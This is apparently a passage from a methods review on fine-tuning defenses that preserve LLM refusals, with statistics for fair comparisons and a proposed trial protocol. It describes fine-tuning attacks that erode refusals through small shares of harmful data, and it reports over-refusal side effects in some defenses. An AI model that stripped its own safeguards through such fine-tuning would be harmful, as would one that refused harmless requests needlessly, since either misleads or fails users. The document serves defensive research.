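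These models had no earlier safety training. In a manual check, LLaMA-7B without the safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, which isn't quite the same as preserving refusals it has already learned.

Later tests found the same side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeats the method with 1,000 safety examples and reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful requests but refused over 20% of harmless ones that looked harmful. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brought diminishing gains and more needless refusals.

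The choice of examples can matter even more than the number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, taken from either of two public datasets. These are Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmful scores over seven tasks:

| Method | Examples from Aegis | Examples from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 20.24% | 20.24% |
| Random selection | 7.50% | 59.23% |
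| Best rival way of choosing or rewriting examples | 6.04% | 20.46% |
| DataRx | 4.31% | 13.70% |

DataRx picks the requests on which the model's own answer differs most from the safe reply. The paper's abstract highlights the drop from 59.23% to 13.70%, but random selection from BeaverTails was probably an unfair comparison. BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe answers, and other researchers use the unsafe ones for attacks. Zhang and colleagues restricted DataRx to refusals but don't mention doing the same for random selection. If they didn't, random selection added harmful training examples. With Aegis, DataRx's lead over random selection was only 3.2 points.

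Generic safety examples also don't prevent every kind of harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned acceptable behavior from research data and then misapplied it to privacy-sensitive requests. Adding four times as many safety examples as training examples didn't reliably fix this.

### Saving the safety prompt for later

Many companies put a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe, in front of every user's message. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that leaving this prompt out during fine-tuning kept the model much safer than including it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with three seeds and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests, counting an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst rating.

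| Safety prompt | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In training and use | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| In neither | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Only in use | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Using the safety prompt only after training lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy barely changed, from 72.71% with no safety prompt to 72.40%, while the harmful score fell from 22.75% to 4.50%. Lyu and colleagues also tried stopping ordinary training earlier as an alternative, but it gave a worse balance of safety and accuracy.

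They then tested the prompt method against safety examples. Without a safety prompt, adding 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset cut the harmful score from 11.00% to 0.25%. But those test requests resembled the examples in style. On 100 harmful requests written like mathematics problems, the examples reduced the score only from 22% to 14%, while the prompt method alone reduced it to 5%. Testing only on familiar requests would have made safety examples look like a complete solution.

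In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a related method called BackdoorAlign. The provider adds a secret string of 150 random tokens to a few safety examples and trains the model to associate the string with safe behavior, then adds the same string to users' prompts. Eleven safety examples reportedly restored safety to nearly its original level.

### Filtering the data

Ordinary content filters remove openly harmful examples but miss those that look harmless and still weaken refusals. DataShield uses the model's activations to find these examples. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how each example would change the model and removes those that push it in the same direction as unsafe answers.

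Removing the top 20% of Tulu 3, a public training set with 939,343 examples, reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22% and mostly preserved general ability in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It also worked better than a filter that used a language model as judge. Analyzing the examples took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, so a provider could easily do this.

Filtering leaves fewer examples and therefore usually fewer training steps, which might preserve safety by itself. A fair test should include a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

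### Who can use the cheap methods

| Method | Company training its own copy | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Provider of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings | yes | only settings the service exposes | yes |
| Weight averaging | yes | no | yes |
| Safety examples | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety prompt only in use | yes | yes, if it controls the prompt | yes, if it can enforce the prompt |
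| Filtering | yes | only filters that don't need the weights | yes |

An attacker with the weights would skip all of these methods, so a defense for open weights needs a comparator that also acts before release.

### Counting weak baselines

Nobody seems to have counted how often defense papers use weak comparators, but researchers have done this in another field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and related systems and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

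McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also runs faster at lower accuracy. The second was to use an efficient standard method for that type of equation. By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) used weak baselines, 14 used fair ones and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim weren't sure whether a paper had broken a rule, they generally assumed it hadn't.

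They also repeated ten results with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method now beat machine learning. They had concentrated on highly cited papers with relatively simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

The 79% figure can't be applied to defense papers either. Fluid researchers have spent decades improving their numerical methods, and experts can often say which one is efficient for a given equation, but defenses have no such established standard. The researchers, the incentives and the resources needed to run a good baseline also differ.

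But the approach would work for defenses. Reviewers could collect every paper from a given period that claims to beat a rival, check each against written rules and rerun some of the comparisons. The rule about equal accuracy would become a rule to compare harmful scores at equal utility. Suppose a defense halves the harmful score but lowers accuracy by 4 points. An earlier checkpoint of the undefended model might have the same accuracy and be just as safe, so reviewers should compare the defense with that checkpoint. The rule about efficient methods would require a comparison with a strong, well-tuned rival from the same setting.

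### Three comparators

In every test, researchers should also fine-tune an undefended model on the same data, choosing settings to suit the task as a customer would. This shows how much harm there is to prevent. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, an instruction dataset, the harmful score was 0% even with default settings. By this measure, a comparison on that dataset could not distinguish an effective defense from an ineffective one.

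A new defense should also be compared with the best simple method available to the same user. If lowering the learning rate or adding 500 safety examples works as well, most people have no reason to adopt something more complicated. Using the same simple method across studies also helps prevent biocreep, because each new defense then has to do more than match the last one.

The remaining comparator is the best published defense for the same stage and setting. Without it, a paper can show that a new defense works but not that it improves on existing defenses. A defense that uses fewer resources or is easier to use might only need to be non-inferior to the published one, but its developers should state that goal before the test.

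### Equal tuning and equal data

Giving every method the same learning rate does not tune them equally well. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants whose inventors had reported them as improvements. The methods worked best at different learning rates, and once the researchers had tuned each one, their best results were within 1% to 2% of each other. The study measured task performance rather than safety, but a shared learning rate could distort a comparison of defenses in the same way.

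Each method should have its own range of settings and the same budget for searching it. Otherwise, the method with more trials is more likely to get a high score by chance. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 equally good settings will beat the best of five by about 1.1 points on average. Researchers can remove this advantage by rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds, but a larger search will still find better settings when the settings affect results.

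Giving each method the same number of tuning trials favors methods with few settings, because 20 trials cover one setting much more thoroughly than they cover four. This is partly fair, since users also have to find good settings. Researchers could instead give each method the same amount of computing time, which favors methods that train quickly. In either case, they should count failed trials and report the total.

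Tuning every method equally is practical for models of this size. Trying 20 settings for each of five methods on three models would take 300 runs. Kim and colleagues needed about 45 minutes for one epoch of Dolly on two GPUs, so 300 such runs would take a little over nine days on the same machine, plus testing time.

Methods should have equal access to safety data as well. DataRx uses 1% as many safety examples as task examples, while in *GR-SAP* (2026) safety examples make up a tenth of the training set by default. If a new defense uses 1,000 safety examples to find important weights, the researchers should also test simply mixing those 1,000 examples into the training data. They should apply the same quality checks to the safety data in both cases. The random selection from BeaverTails probably went wrong because it lacked such checks. Some test requests should be unlike any of the safety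 examples.

### Who should tune the rivals

Researchers proposing a new defense shouldn't tune rival defenses without help from the people who developed them, who know those methods better and want them to do well. Those developers could suggest ranges of settings before the test, and an automated search could then use the same budget for every method. TamperBench's search, for example, made Booster more effective against a weak attack.

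An independent team would be better still, but it may misunderstand an unfamiliar method. The team that re-tested RepNoise and TAR reduced this risk by consulting the inventors. Some inventors won't reply or will keep asking for changes, so researchers need to set a deadline. After it passes, they should start from the published code and settings, try nearby settings, and report what advice they received.

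### Choosing the best rival when results conflict

Researchers may not agree on which existing defense is best. SaLoRA did well in its own paper's tests but worse than ordinary LoRA in the WSR-Tune paper's tests. It helps to look first for independent teams' results in a similar setting, then run a small pilot with the leading candidates. The final test needs new seeds and different test requests, because luck usually inflates the pilot's top score a little.

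The choice of comparator also depends on how much utility researchers are willing to lose. In Kim and colleagues' results on Dolly, A-GEM was the safest method, but its MT-Bench score was 0.65 points below that of default fine-tuning. If the largest acceptable loss were 0.2 points, the best comparator would be weight averaging, and at 0.1 points it would be ordinary fine-tuning with tuned settings. Researchers therefore need to set the limit before they choose the comparator.

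If the pilot doesn't show which of two candidate comparators is stronger, the final test should include both. Researchers who keep only one may unintentionally choose the weaker.

### Comparing defenses from different stages

Users can choose between defenses that act at different stages, although some researchers compare only defenses from the same stage. A company that trains its own model can mix in safety examples during fine-tuning or repair the weights afterwards, and it needs to know which works better. *SafeCOMM* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for telecommunications models, testing safety examples alongside two repair methods, SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE. *LSSF* (2026) compares a new repair method with Lisa, which acts during training.

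A comparison of defenses is fair if the same person could use every method and all methods share the same starting model, customer data, judge, and final tests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes one way to include defenses applied before fine-tuning. Every model is first aligned on a safety dataset and then fine-tuned on a mixture of task data and harmful examples. Each defense replaces the ordinary training at one of these stages and leaves the other unchanged.

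Seth and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the stages in general. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics, a simple repair method raised its refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7%, compared with 93.7% for the best method that acts during training. After the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was trained on programming, repair raised the rate from 13.6% to only 68.0%, compared with 89.0% for the best method that acts during training. Repair may therefore work better when there is less damage to undo.

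The 96.7% refusal rate is also well above Llama-3.1-8B's 80.3% before any fine-tuning, so the repair did more than restore lost safety. It may have made the model refuse more harmless requests too. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this side effect both for safety examples and for SafeLoRA on a Llama model, so it can occur with methods from either stage.

Defenses at different stages also differ in running time and in the models or data they require. Repair can take seconds but requires a copy of the original aligned model and often the unaligned base model. Training-stage methods can take hours and require the customer's data. Researchers should report running time and these requirements separately from safety, because a provider with thousands of customers may accept a slightly higher harmful score to avoid retraining every model.

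## Setting margins and the number of runs

Unlike withholding treatment in a clinical trial, leaving a model undefended in an experiment harms no patients, so every comparison of defenses can have three arms: the new defense, the comparator and no defense. Researchers can then measure the comparator's effect anew in each comparison.

A margin based on the effect reported in an earlier paper can be so wide that a defense passes despite being less safe than no defense. In its original paper, SafeLoRA cut the harmful score from 86.67% to 6.67%, an effect of 80 points. If a new defense must keep 80% of that effect, it may score up to 16 points worse than SafeLoRA. In the SaLoRA paper's set-up, where SafeLoRA scored 15.7% and the undefended model 23.7%, a new defense could then score 31.7% and pass. Using SafeLoRA's 8-point effect in that set-up would lower the limit to 17.3%.

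The calculations below use 95% confidence intervals and aim for 90% power, so a defense that is truly as good as the plan requires has a 90% chance of passing. The retention fractions, margins and ceilings are assumptions, as is any other number introduced with "suppose" or "assume". Researchers should replace them with their own standards and pilot results.

### A utility margin from the gain

The natural measure of a defense's cost to customers is how much of the gain from fine-tuning it takes away. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, ordinary LoRA raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 45.94% to 68.46%. If a defense must keep 90% of the gain, the margin is

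0.1 × (68.46 − 45.94) = 2.25 points.

On the 1,319 test questions, this allows about 30 more wrong answers on top of the LoRA model's 416. A customer can more easily decide whether 7% more errors is acceptable than whether 90% is the right fraction.

SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint scored 67.78%, a loss of 0.68 points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to 2.9 points, so SafeLoRA fails. But both models answered the same questions, so only discordant questions, which one model got right and the other got wrong, affect the difference in their scores. If these make up a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

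| Discordant questions | Lower limit for SafeLoRA | Within the 2.25-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −1.8 | yes |
| 8% | −2.2 | yes |
| 10% | −2.4 | no |
| 20% | −3.1 | no |

The verdict changes at about 112 discordant questions, or 8.5%. The paper doesn't report this number.

Research on compressed models gives some idea of how high the discordance might be. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published question-by-question results for models and their compressed copies. On GSM8K, the median share of discordant questions was 7.7%, and the middle half of the comparisons lay between 4.0% and 19.8%. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same Qwen model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy but were discordant on 17.66% of the questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the best LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints separately, so the two may differ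 in adapter rank, adapted layers and number of epochs. Their discordance could easily exceed 8.5%, so nobody has yet shown SafeLoRA to be non-inferior here.

Publishing the answers to each question would settle this part of the uncertainty with almost no effort, but researchers rarely do it. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

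A margin based on the gain from fine-tuning works badly when the gain is small. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-4B's accuracy on BoolQ from 87.19% to 90.06%, which gives a margin of 0.29 points (a tenth of the gain), or about five of the 1,600 test questions. Even if the two models being compared differed in correctness on only 5% of questions, a test with 90% power would need about 64,000 questions. Researchers can still use such a task to measure safety, but they should state that it can't show non-inferior utility.

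Very large gains, by contrast, make the margin too wide. Qwen-8B went from 23.73% to 77.73% on Science10k, so a rule that requires keeping 90% of the gain would allow a loss of 5.4 points, or about a quarter more errors. Part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. Singh found that changing only the answer-extraction software moved one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same lenient extraction for every model and capping the margin, for example at 3 points.

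### Retaining the comparator's protection

The safety margin can follow the same logic. Write H_U for the harmful score of the undefended arm, H_C for the comparator and H_N for the new defense. The new defense must keep at least a fraction f of the comparator's effect:

H_U − H_N > f × (H_U − H_C),

which is the same as

(1 − f)H_U − H_N + fH_C > 0.

Statisticians developed this retained-effect test for three-arm drug trials. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) extends it to many kinds of outcome. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the ‘gold standard’ design* (Mütze, Konietschke and colleagues, 2016) states it for outcomes where lower is better, as it is for the harmful score.

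Suppose the undefended model scores 40%, the new defense 14% and the comparator 10%, and f is 0.8. The comparator removes 30 points of harm, so the new defense must remove at least 24, and it removes 26. The formula gives

0.2 × 40 − 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 points.

Whether this is convincing depends on the standard errors. If the arms are independent, the standard error of the result is

√(SE_N² + f²SE_C² + (1 − f)²SE_U²).

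With a standard error of 2 points in each arm, the combined standard error is 2.6 and the interval runs from −3.1 to 7.1. Because the interval includes zero, we can't conclude that the new defense keeps 80% of the effect. With a standard error of 0.7 points in each arm, the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 and the defense passes.

Even that result depends on how many runs produced the 0.7. When researchers estimate standard errors from a few runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and they should use a larger one from the t distribution. With ten runs per arm, the interval is 0.1 to 3.9 and the defense still passes, but with five it is −0.1 to 4.1 and the defense fails. Mütze and colleagues simulated trials with f = 0.8 and 30 observations in total. For continuous outcomes, they advised against the multiplier from the normal distribution and recommended either the t distribution or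 a permutation test, which shuffles the results among the arms thousands of times to measure how often chance alone produces such a strong result.

The choice of f can also decide whether a defense passes. At f = 0.5, the same three scores give 11 points, and the defense passes easily even with a standard error of 2 in each arm. At f = 0.9, they give −1, and if those are the true scores, more runs won't help it pass. Extra fine-tuning runs are much cheaper than extra patients, so researchers have less reason than drug companies to settle for 50%.

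In the example, f = 0.8 allows six more harmful answers per hundred requests than the comparator gives. The European Medicines Agency says a margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective. If lowering the learning rate alone prevented seven harmful answers per hundred, a margin of six would be far too large, and f should be higher.

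A fixed fraction has another advantage over a fixed number of points. Mielke and Munk point out that it doesn't change if every score shifts or scales by the same amount. Suppose a judge misses half the harmful answers in every arm, so that 40, 14 and 10 become 20, 7 and 5. The new defense still appears to keep 87% of the comparator's effect. False alarms also cancel out if they are equally common in every arm. Judge errors that differ between arms can still bias the result.

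The test makes sense only if the comparator works. In the WSR-Tune paper's tests, SaLoRA had a harmfulness score of 30.75%, compared with 25.86% for ordinary LoRA, which has no defense. With SaLoRA as the comparator and f = 0.8, a new defense could score 29.7% and pass despite being more harmful than no defense. Researchers should therefore first check that the comparator beats the undefended arm. This check usually needs no extra runs, because the comparator's full effect is much larger than the margin. In the worked example, the full effect is 30 points, with an interval from 24 to 36 even when each arm has a standard error of 2.

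Some statisticians would check the new treatment against placebo instead, so that it isn't rejected because the comparator failed. In a depression trial that Mielke and Munk use as an example, 26 of 88 patients recovered on placebo, 31 of 84 on paroxetine, an established drug, and 43 of 86 on the newer duloxetine. Duloxetine's advantage over placebo was 20 points, with an interval from 6 to 35. Paroxetine's was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21, so it might have had no effect. It would be wrong to dismiss duloxetine for that reason, but saying that it retains 80% of paroxetine's effect would mean very little. Researchers comparing defenses can check both the new defense and the established one against the undefended arm. If only the new defense beats that arm, they can report that it works and drop the claim about retained effect.

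Mielke and Munk also found that the best ratio of observations for the new treatment, comparator and placebo is roughly 1 : f : (1 − f), so 30 runs with f = 0.8 would split into 15, 12 and 3. This takes about 20% fewer runs than equal groups for the same precision. However, three undefended runs are too few to estimate that arm's variance well, and the rule suits cases where that variance is less than about twice the new treatment's. The undefended arm also determines the utility margin. Equal groups are usually worth the extra runs, and they let researchers give each seed to all three arms, calculate the retained-effect formula for each seed, and use the spread of those values to measure chance variation.

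### When a ceiling is better

A defense can keep most of a comparator's effect and still leave a model too unsafe to release. If the undefended model scored 90% and the comparator 40%, a defense with f = 0.8 could score 50%. A provider deciding whether to host the model needs an absolute ceiling, such as a harmful score below 5%, and the whole confidence interval should lie under it.

A ceiling is also more useful when the comparator has little harm to prevent. On GSM8K, Llama-8B scored 6.93% with LoRA and 3.18% with SafeLoRA. A rival that had to keep 80% of this effect could give only about 14 more harmful answers to the 1,840 prompts than SafeLoRA did. Few providers would care about a difference that small, and ruling it out would be very hard. A 5% ceiling is much easier to apply because SafeLoRA's interval (2.4% to 4.0%) lies below it and LoRA's (5.8% to 8.1%) lies above it. These intervals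 account only for chance in the choice of prompts.

But an undefended model can also meet the ceiling. After training on Science10k with ordinary LoRA, Llama-8B scored 3.62%, so a defense that met the 5% ceiling there might have contributed nothing. The right ceiling also depends on the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will score 4%. Researchers should set the ceiling for a named judge and set of prompts, and report the undefended model's score next to it.

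Showing that a model's rate of harmful answers is below a low ceiling takes many prompts. For a ceiling of 1%, researchers need 368 prompts with no harmful answers, because a model with a true rate of 1% would give no harmful answers to that many prompts 2.5% of the time (0.99³⁶⁸). If they allow one harmful answer, they need more than 550 prompts.

### How many prompts

Suppose two methods are equally good and answer the same prompts. To rule out a loss of δ, the number of prompts must be about

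n = 10.5 × d / δ²,

where d is again the discordant share. The 10.5 is (1.96 + 1.28)², in which 1.96 comes from the confidence interval and 1.28 from the 90% power. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, the test needs about 2,630 prompts.

| Discordant share | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,250 | 1,310 | 580 |
| 10% | 10,500 | 2,630 | 1,170 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 5,250 | 2,340 |

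Most safety tests are far smaller. With 10% discordance, the smallest margin a test can support is 4.9 points with the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, 4.5 points with the 520 of AdvBench, and 2.4 points even with the 1,840 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled.

Researchers can estimate the disagreement rate d in a pilot, but it is unlikely to be very small. Larsen found that an unchanged model, given the same harmful prompts repeatedly, sometimes refused and sometimes complied on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Answers from two models trained with different methods will usually differ more often than repeated answers from one model.

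The test needs more questions if the new method is slightly worse, because its true loss is then closer to the margin. On GSM8K, with 10% discordance and a 2.25-point margin, the test would need about 2,080 questions if the models were equally accurate. If the true loss were 0.68 points, it would need about 4,300, more than three times the size of the GSM8K test set.

Testing for equivalence takes more prompts than testing for non-inferiority because the interval has to fit inside the margin on both sides. If there is no true difference, the factor of 10.5 rises to 13.0. Singh's published sample sizes are too small because the formula behind them allows for failure on only one side. Tests of the recommended size would have about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

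A test can also be too small to separate the systems in an ordinary ranking. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose between options, has 322 items in its main test set. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At that rate, the smallest gap the test can detect is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8.

A more detailed score can reduce the number of prompts needed. For trials that test whether two treatments are similar, the European Medicines Agency advises against turning a continuous measure into a yes-or-no one, because this makes differences harder to detect. StrongREJECT's scores from 0 to 1 contain more information than a harmful-or-not label. But a loss of 0.02 on such a scale is harder to interpret, so researchers who use it should also report the number of harmful answers.

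### Why more prompts cannot replace more seeds

All these figures describe two particular trained models. A claim about two methods also has to allow for the luck of each training run. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference between the methods from one pair of runs to the next. With a single run of each method,

variance of the measured difference = τ² + d/n.

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 3 points and d is 10%:

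| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 3.4 points | ±6.6 points |
| 2,630 | 3.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100,000 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points |

A test with 100,000 prompts is hardly better than one with 2,630, and neither could support a 2-point margin. That takes more runs. If s is the standard deviation of the measured differences between paired runs, the number of runs of each method is about

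R = 10.5 × s² / δ².

With s = 3 and δ = 2, the formula gives 24 runs per arm, or about 26 with the t distribution. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the same formula for 80% power, with 8 in place of 10.5, which would reduce the number to 18. Three arms with 24 runs each make 72 runs for one model and one dataset.

A spread of 3 points may be too optimistic. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, compliance varied by 9 points across five seeds. Five random values span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so that range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 points for one method and 5.5 for the difference between two. A 2-point margin would then require nearly 80 runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that LoRA runs with different seeds varied about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item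 test would predict.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that two runs per method can be too few to establish equivalence. An earlier study by Knopov had compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006, but the study failed to show equivalence within 0.01. Simulations based on those runs indicate that it had about a 3% chance of doing so. It would have needed twelve runs per method for 80% power, even if the methods were identical.

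Researchers sometimes hide this uncertainty by accident. If they test five models on 440 prompts and treat the 2,200 answers as independent, the interval will be too narrow. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), pooling five seeds this way typically made intervals half as wide as they should have been. A two-level bootstrap avoids this mistake by repeatedly drawing a random sample of runs and a random sample of test items, and recalculating the difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval.

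Averaging the seeds and then resampling only the test cases is also wrong. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), that method gave an improvement of 0.0037 with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When the researchers resampled the seeds too, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect. They also note that five paired seeds can never reach p < 0.05 on the Wilcoxon test, a common test based on ranks, because the p-value is 0.0625 even if one method wins with all five.

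A pilot can show how much runs vary, but a small pilot often underestimates the variation. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance, instead of the pilot's estimate, made studies much less likely to end up too small. If ten pairs of pilot runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the upper 80% limit is 3.9, and planning with that limit raises the number of runs from 24 to 40.

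More seeds can't replace more prompts either. Twenty-four runs on the same 440 prompts give a precise estimate for those prompts, but a method may happen to suit them better than other requests of the same kind. Similarly, 24 runs of Llama on one benchmark don't show whether the result holds for other models or benchmarks.

### Passing on both safety and utility

A useful defense has to pass both the safety test and the utility test. Requiring both doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, so neither test needs a stricter threshold. A defense that is inadequate on safety or utility would have to pass the corresponding test by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The risk would rise only if researchers counted a defense as successful for passing either test alone.

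Requiring a defense to pass both tests lowers power. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a good defense passes both only 81% of the time. Adding a third test, for needless refusals, lowers this to 73%. To restore 90% joint power with two tests, each needs about 95% power, which raises the number of runs in the example from 24 to 29. Three tests would need about 32 runs.

Safety and utility results probably aren't independent. A run that happens to learn less from the data may stay safer but be less accurate, so chance variation that helps a defense on one test tends to hurt it on the other. This can lower the joint power to 80% at worst. Researchers should estimate the correlation in the pilot.

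A large success on one test can't make up for failure on the other. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA's harmful score for Llama-8B was 3.75 points below LoRA's, with an interval of 2.3 to 5.2 that accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. That is good evidence that this SafeLoRA model was safer than the undefended one. We still can't say whether it passes both tests, because the utility result depends on the missing discordance figure.

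A defense can also meet every limit on average when none of its individual models does. Suppose a provider wants a harmful score of at most 10% and an accuracy of at least 66%. Half of a defense's runs have a harmful score of 4% and an accuracy of 64%, and the other half have a harmful score of 14% and an accuracy of 70%. The averages, 9% and 67%, meet both limits, but every model violates one of them. A customer receives a single model, so researchers should also report the share of runs that meet both limits.

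### Worst-case scores and attack budgets

A worst-case score depends on how many attacks the researchers try. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for five runs and 2.16 for 40 runs.

| Attacks tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of finding a weakness that 5% of attacks would expose |
|---|---|---|
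| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 87% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

Suppose two defenses are identical, with an average harmful score of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points across attacks. A team that attacks its own defense five times and the other 40 times should expect worst-case scores of about 36% and 41%, respectively. Its own defense looks 5 points better only because it was attacked fewer times. The last column suggests that the bias can be much greater when attacks tend to fail completely or succeed completely, as they sometimes did against RepNoise and TAR.

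Every defense should therefore face the same attack budget, meaning the same number of attempts, range of settings and amount of training per attempt. Each defense also needs its own search over those settings, because an attacker would look for that particular model's weak points.

If a published study used a larger budget, researchers can partly correct for it. Sort its n results from lowest to highest as x₁ to xₙ. The expected maximum of k of them, chosen at random, is

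Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This makes 40 attacks on one defense comparable with five on another. It works only if the researchers chose the 40 settings at random, and not with software that learned from earlier attempts.

Even with equal budgets, the worst score from a search is a noisy measure. Krishnamachari warns that extreme values generally take many more runs to measure than averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across attacks, the worst score in a search of 40 attacks varies by about 2.4 points between searches, and the difference between two defenses' worst scores varies by about 3.4 points. Ruling out a 5-point disadvantage would take at least five searches, or 200 attacks, for each defense.

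If 40 randomly chosen attacks all fail, up to 8.8% of the attack settings in the same range could still work, at the same 2.5% risk of error. If only five are tried and all fail, the limit is 52%.

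## A model protocol and the objections to it

Suppose a company that sells fine-tuning as a service is deciding whether to adopt a new defense. The plan proposed below draws on evidence from drug trials, defense papers and re-tests. No provider, journal or regulator has adopted it. The margins and sample sizes are examples that a provider should replace with its own.

### The plan to register

| Item | Registered text |
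|---|---|
| Claim | The new defense keeps at least 80% of Lisa's protection and 90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, and it trains faster than Lisa. |
| Setting | A provider trains LoRA adapters on 5,000 customer examples, 2% of them harmful. The customer never receives the weights. |
| Arms | No defense; safety examples mixed into the data; Lisa; the new defense. |
| Models | The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-32B. |
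| Tasks | GSM8K (mathematics), Science10k (science questions with worked answers) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions). |
| Tuning | Try 20 settings per arm and model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In the undefended arm, keep the most accurate setting. In the others, keep the safest setting within 2 points of that accuracy, or the most accurate if none qualifies. |
| Seeds | Five for each arm, model and task, with the same five in every arm. |
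| Checkpoint | The most accurate one on 500 validation questions that don't count toward the result. |
| Primary safety endpoint | The harmful score on 2,000 unpublished harmful requests, averaged over the twelve model-task pairs. |
| Primary utility endpoint | Accuracy on the test questions, averaged the same way. |
| Margins | Safety: remove at least 80% of the harm that Lisa removes. Utility: lose at most 10% of the undefended arm's gain, and never more than 3 points. Needless refusals: at most 5 points above the undefended arm on 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous. |
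| Analysis | 95% confidence intervals that allow for chance in both seeds and prompts. The new defense must stay within all three margins. |
| Stopping point | After all 240 runs. Nobody adds seeds, models or prompts after seeing a safety result. |

Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, stands in for whichever published defense does best in the pilot.

The 2% comes from the error rates of the moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested. If 20% of an upload were harmful, about 2% of the data left after filtering would still be harmful. In the weaker attack that Hossain and colleagues designed, 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps produced StrongREJECT scores as high as 0.56, though with settings chosen to do the most damage.

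A comparison that uses only harmless data could leave too little harm for the defenses to prevent. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless datasets with LoRA and counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, while GSM8K did so in only one of the seven models and MedQA in none. A provider that cares mainly about harmless uploads should register a separate comparison on general instruction data like Alpaca.

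The tuning rule gives each method one setting per model because the provider can't search again for every customer. It assumes that customers accept the default settings. If they can choose the learning rate, the provider should repeat the comparison at the highest rate it allows.

For the safety analysis, researchers calculate the retained-effect formula for every seed in every pair:

K = 0.2 × H_U − H_N + 0.8 × H_C,

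where H_U, H_N and H_C are the harmful scores with no defense, the new defense and Lisa. This gives 60 values of K. The standard error of their average is

√(s²/60 + v²/2,000),

where s is the spread between seeds within a pair and v is the spread between prompts after averaging over all runs.

Cao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of s. For each model and dataset, results from their three seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The median range suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points for one method and about 3.9 for K. If v is 20 points, the standard error is 0.67 and the interval extends about 1.35 points either way. If Lisa removes 15 points of harm, an equally good new defense has an expected K of 3 and would almost certainly pass.

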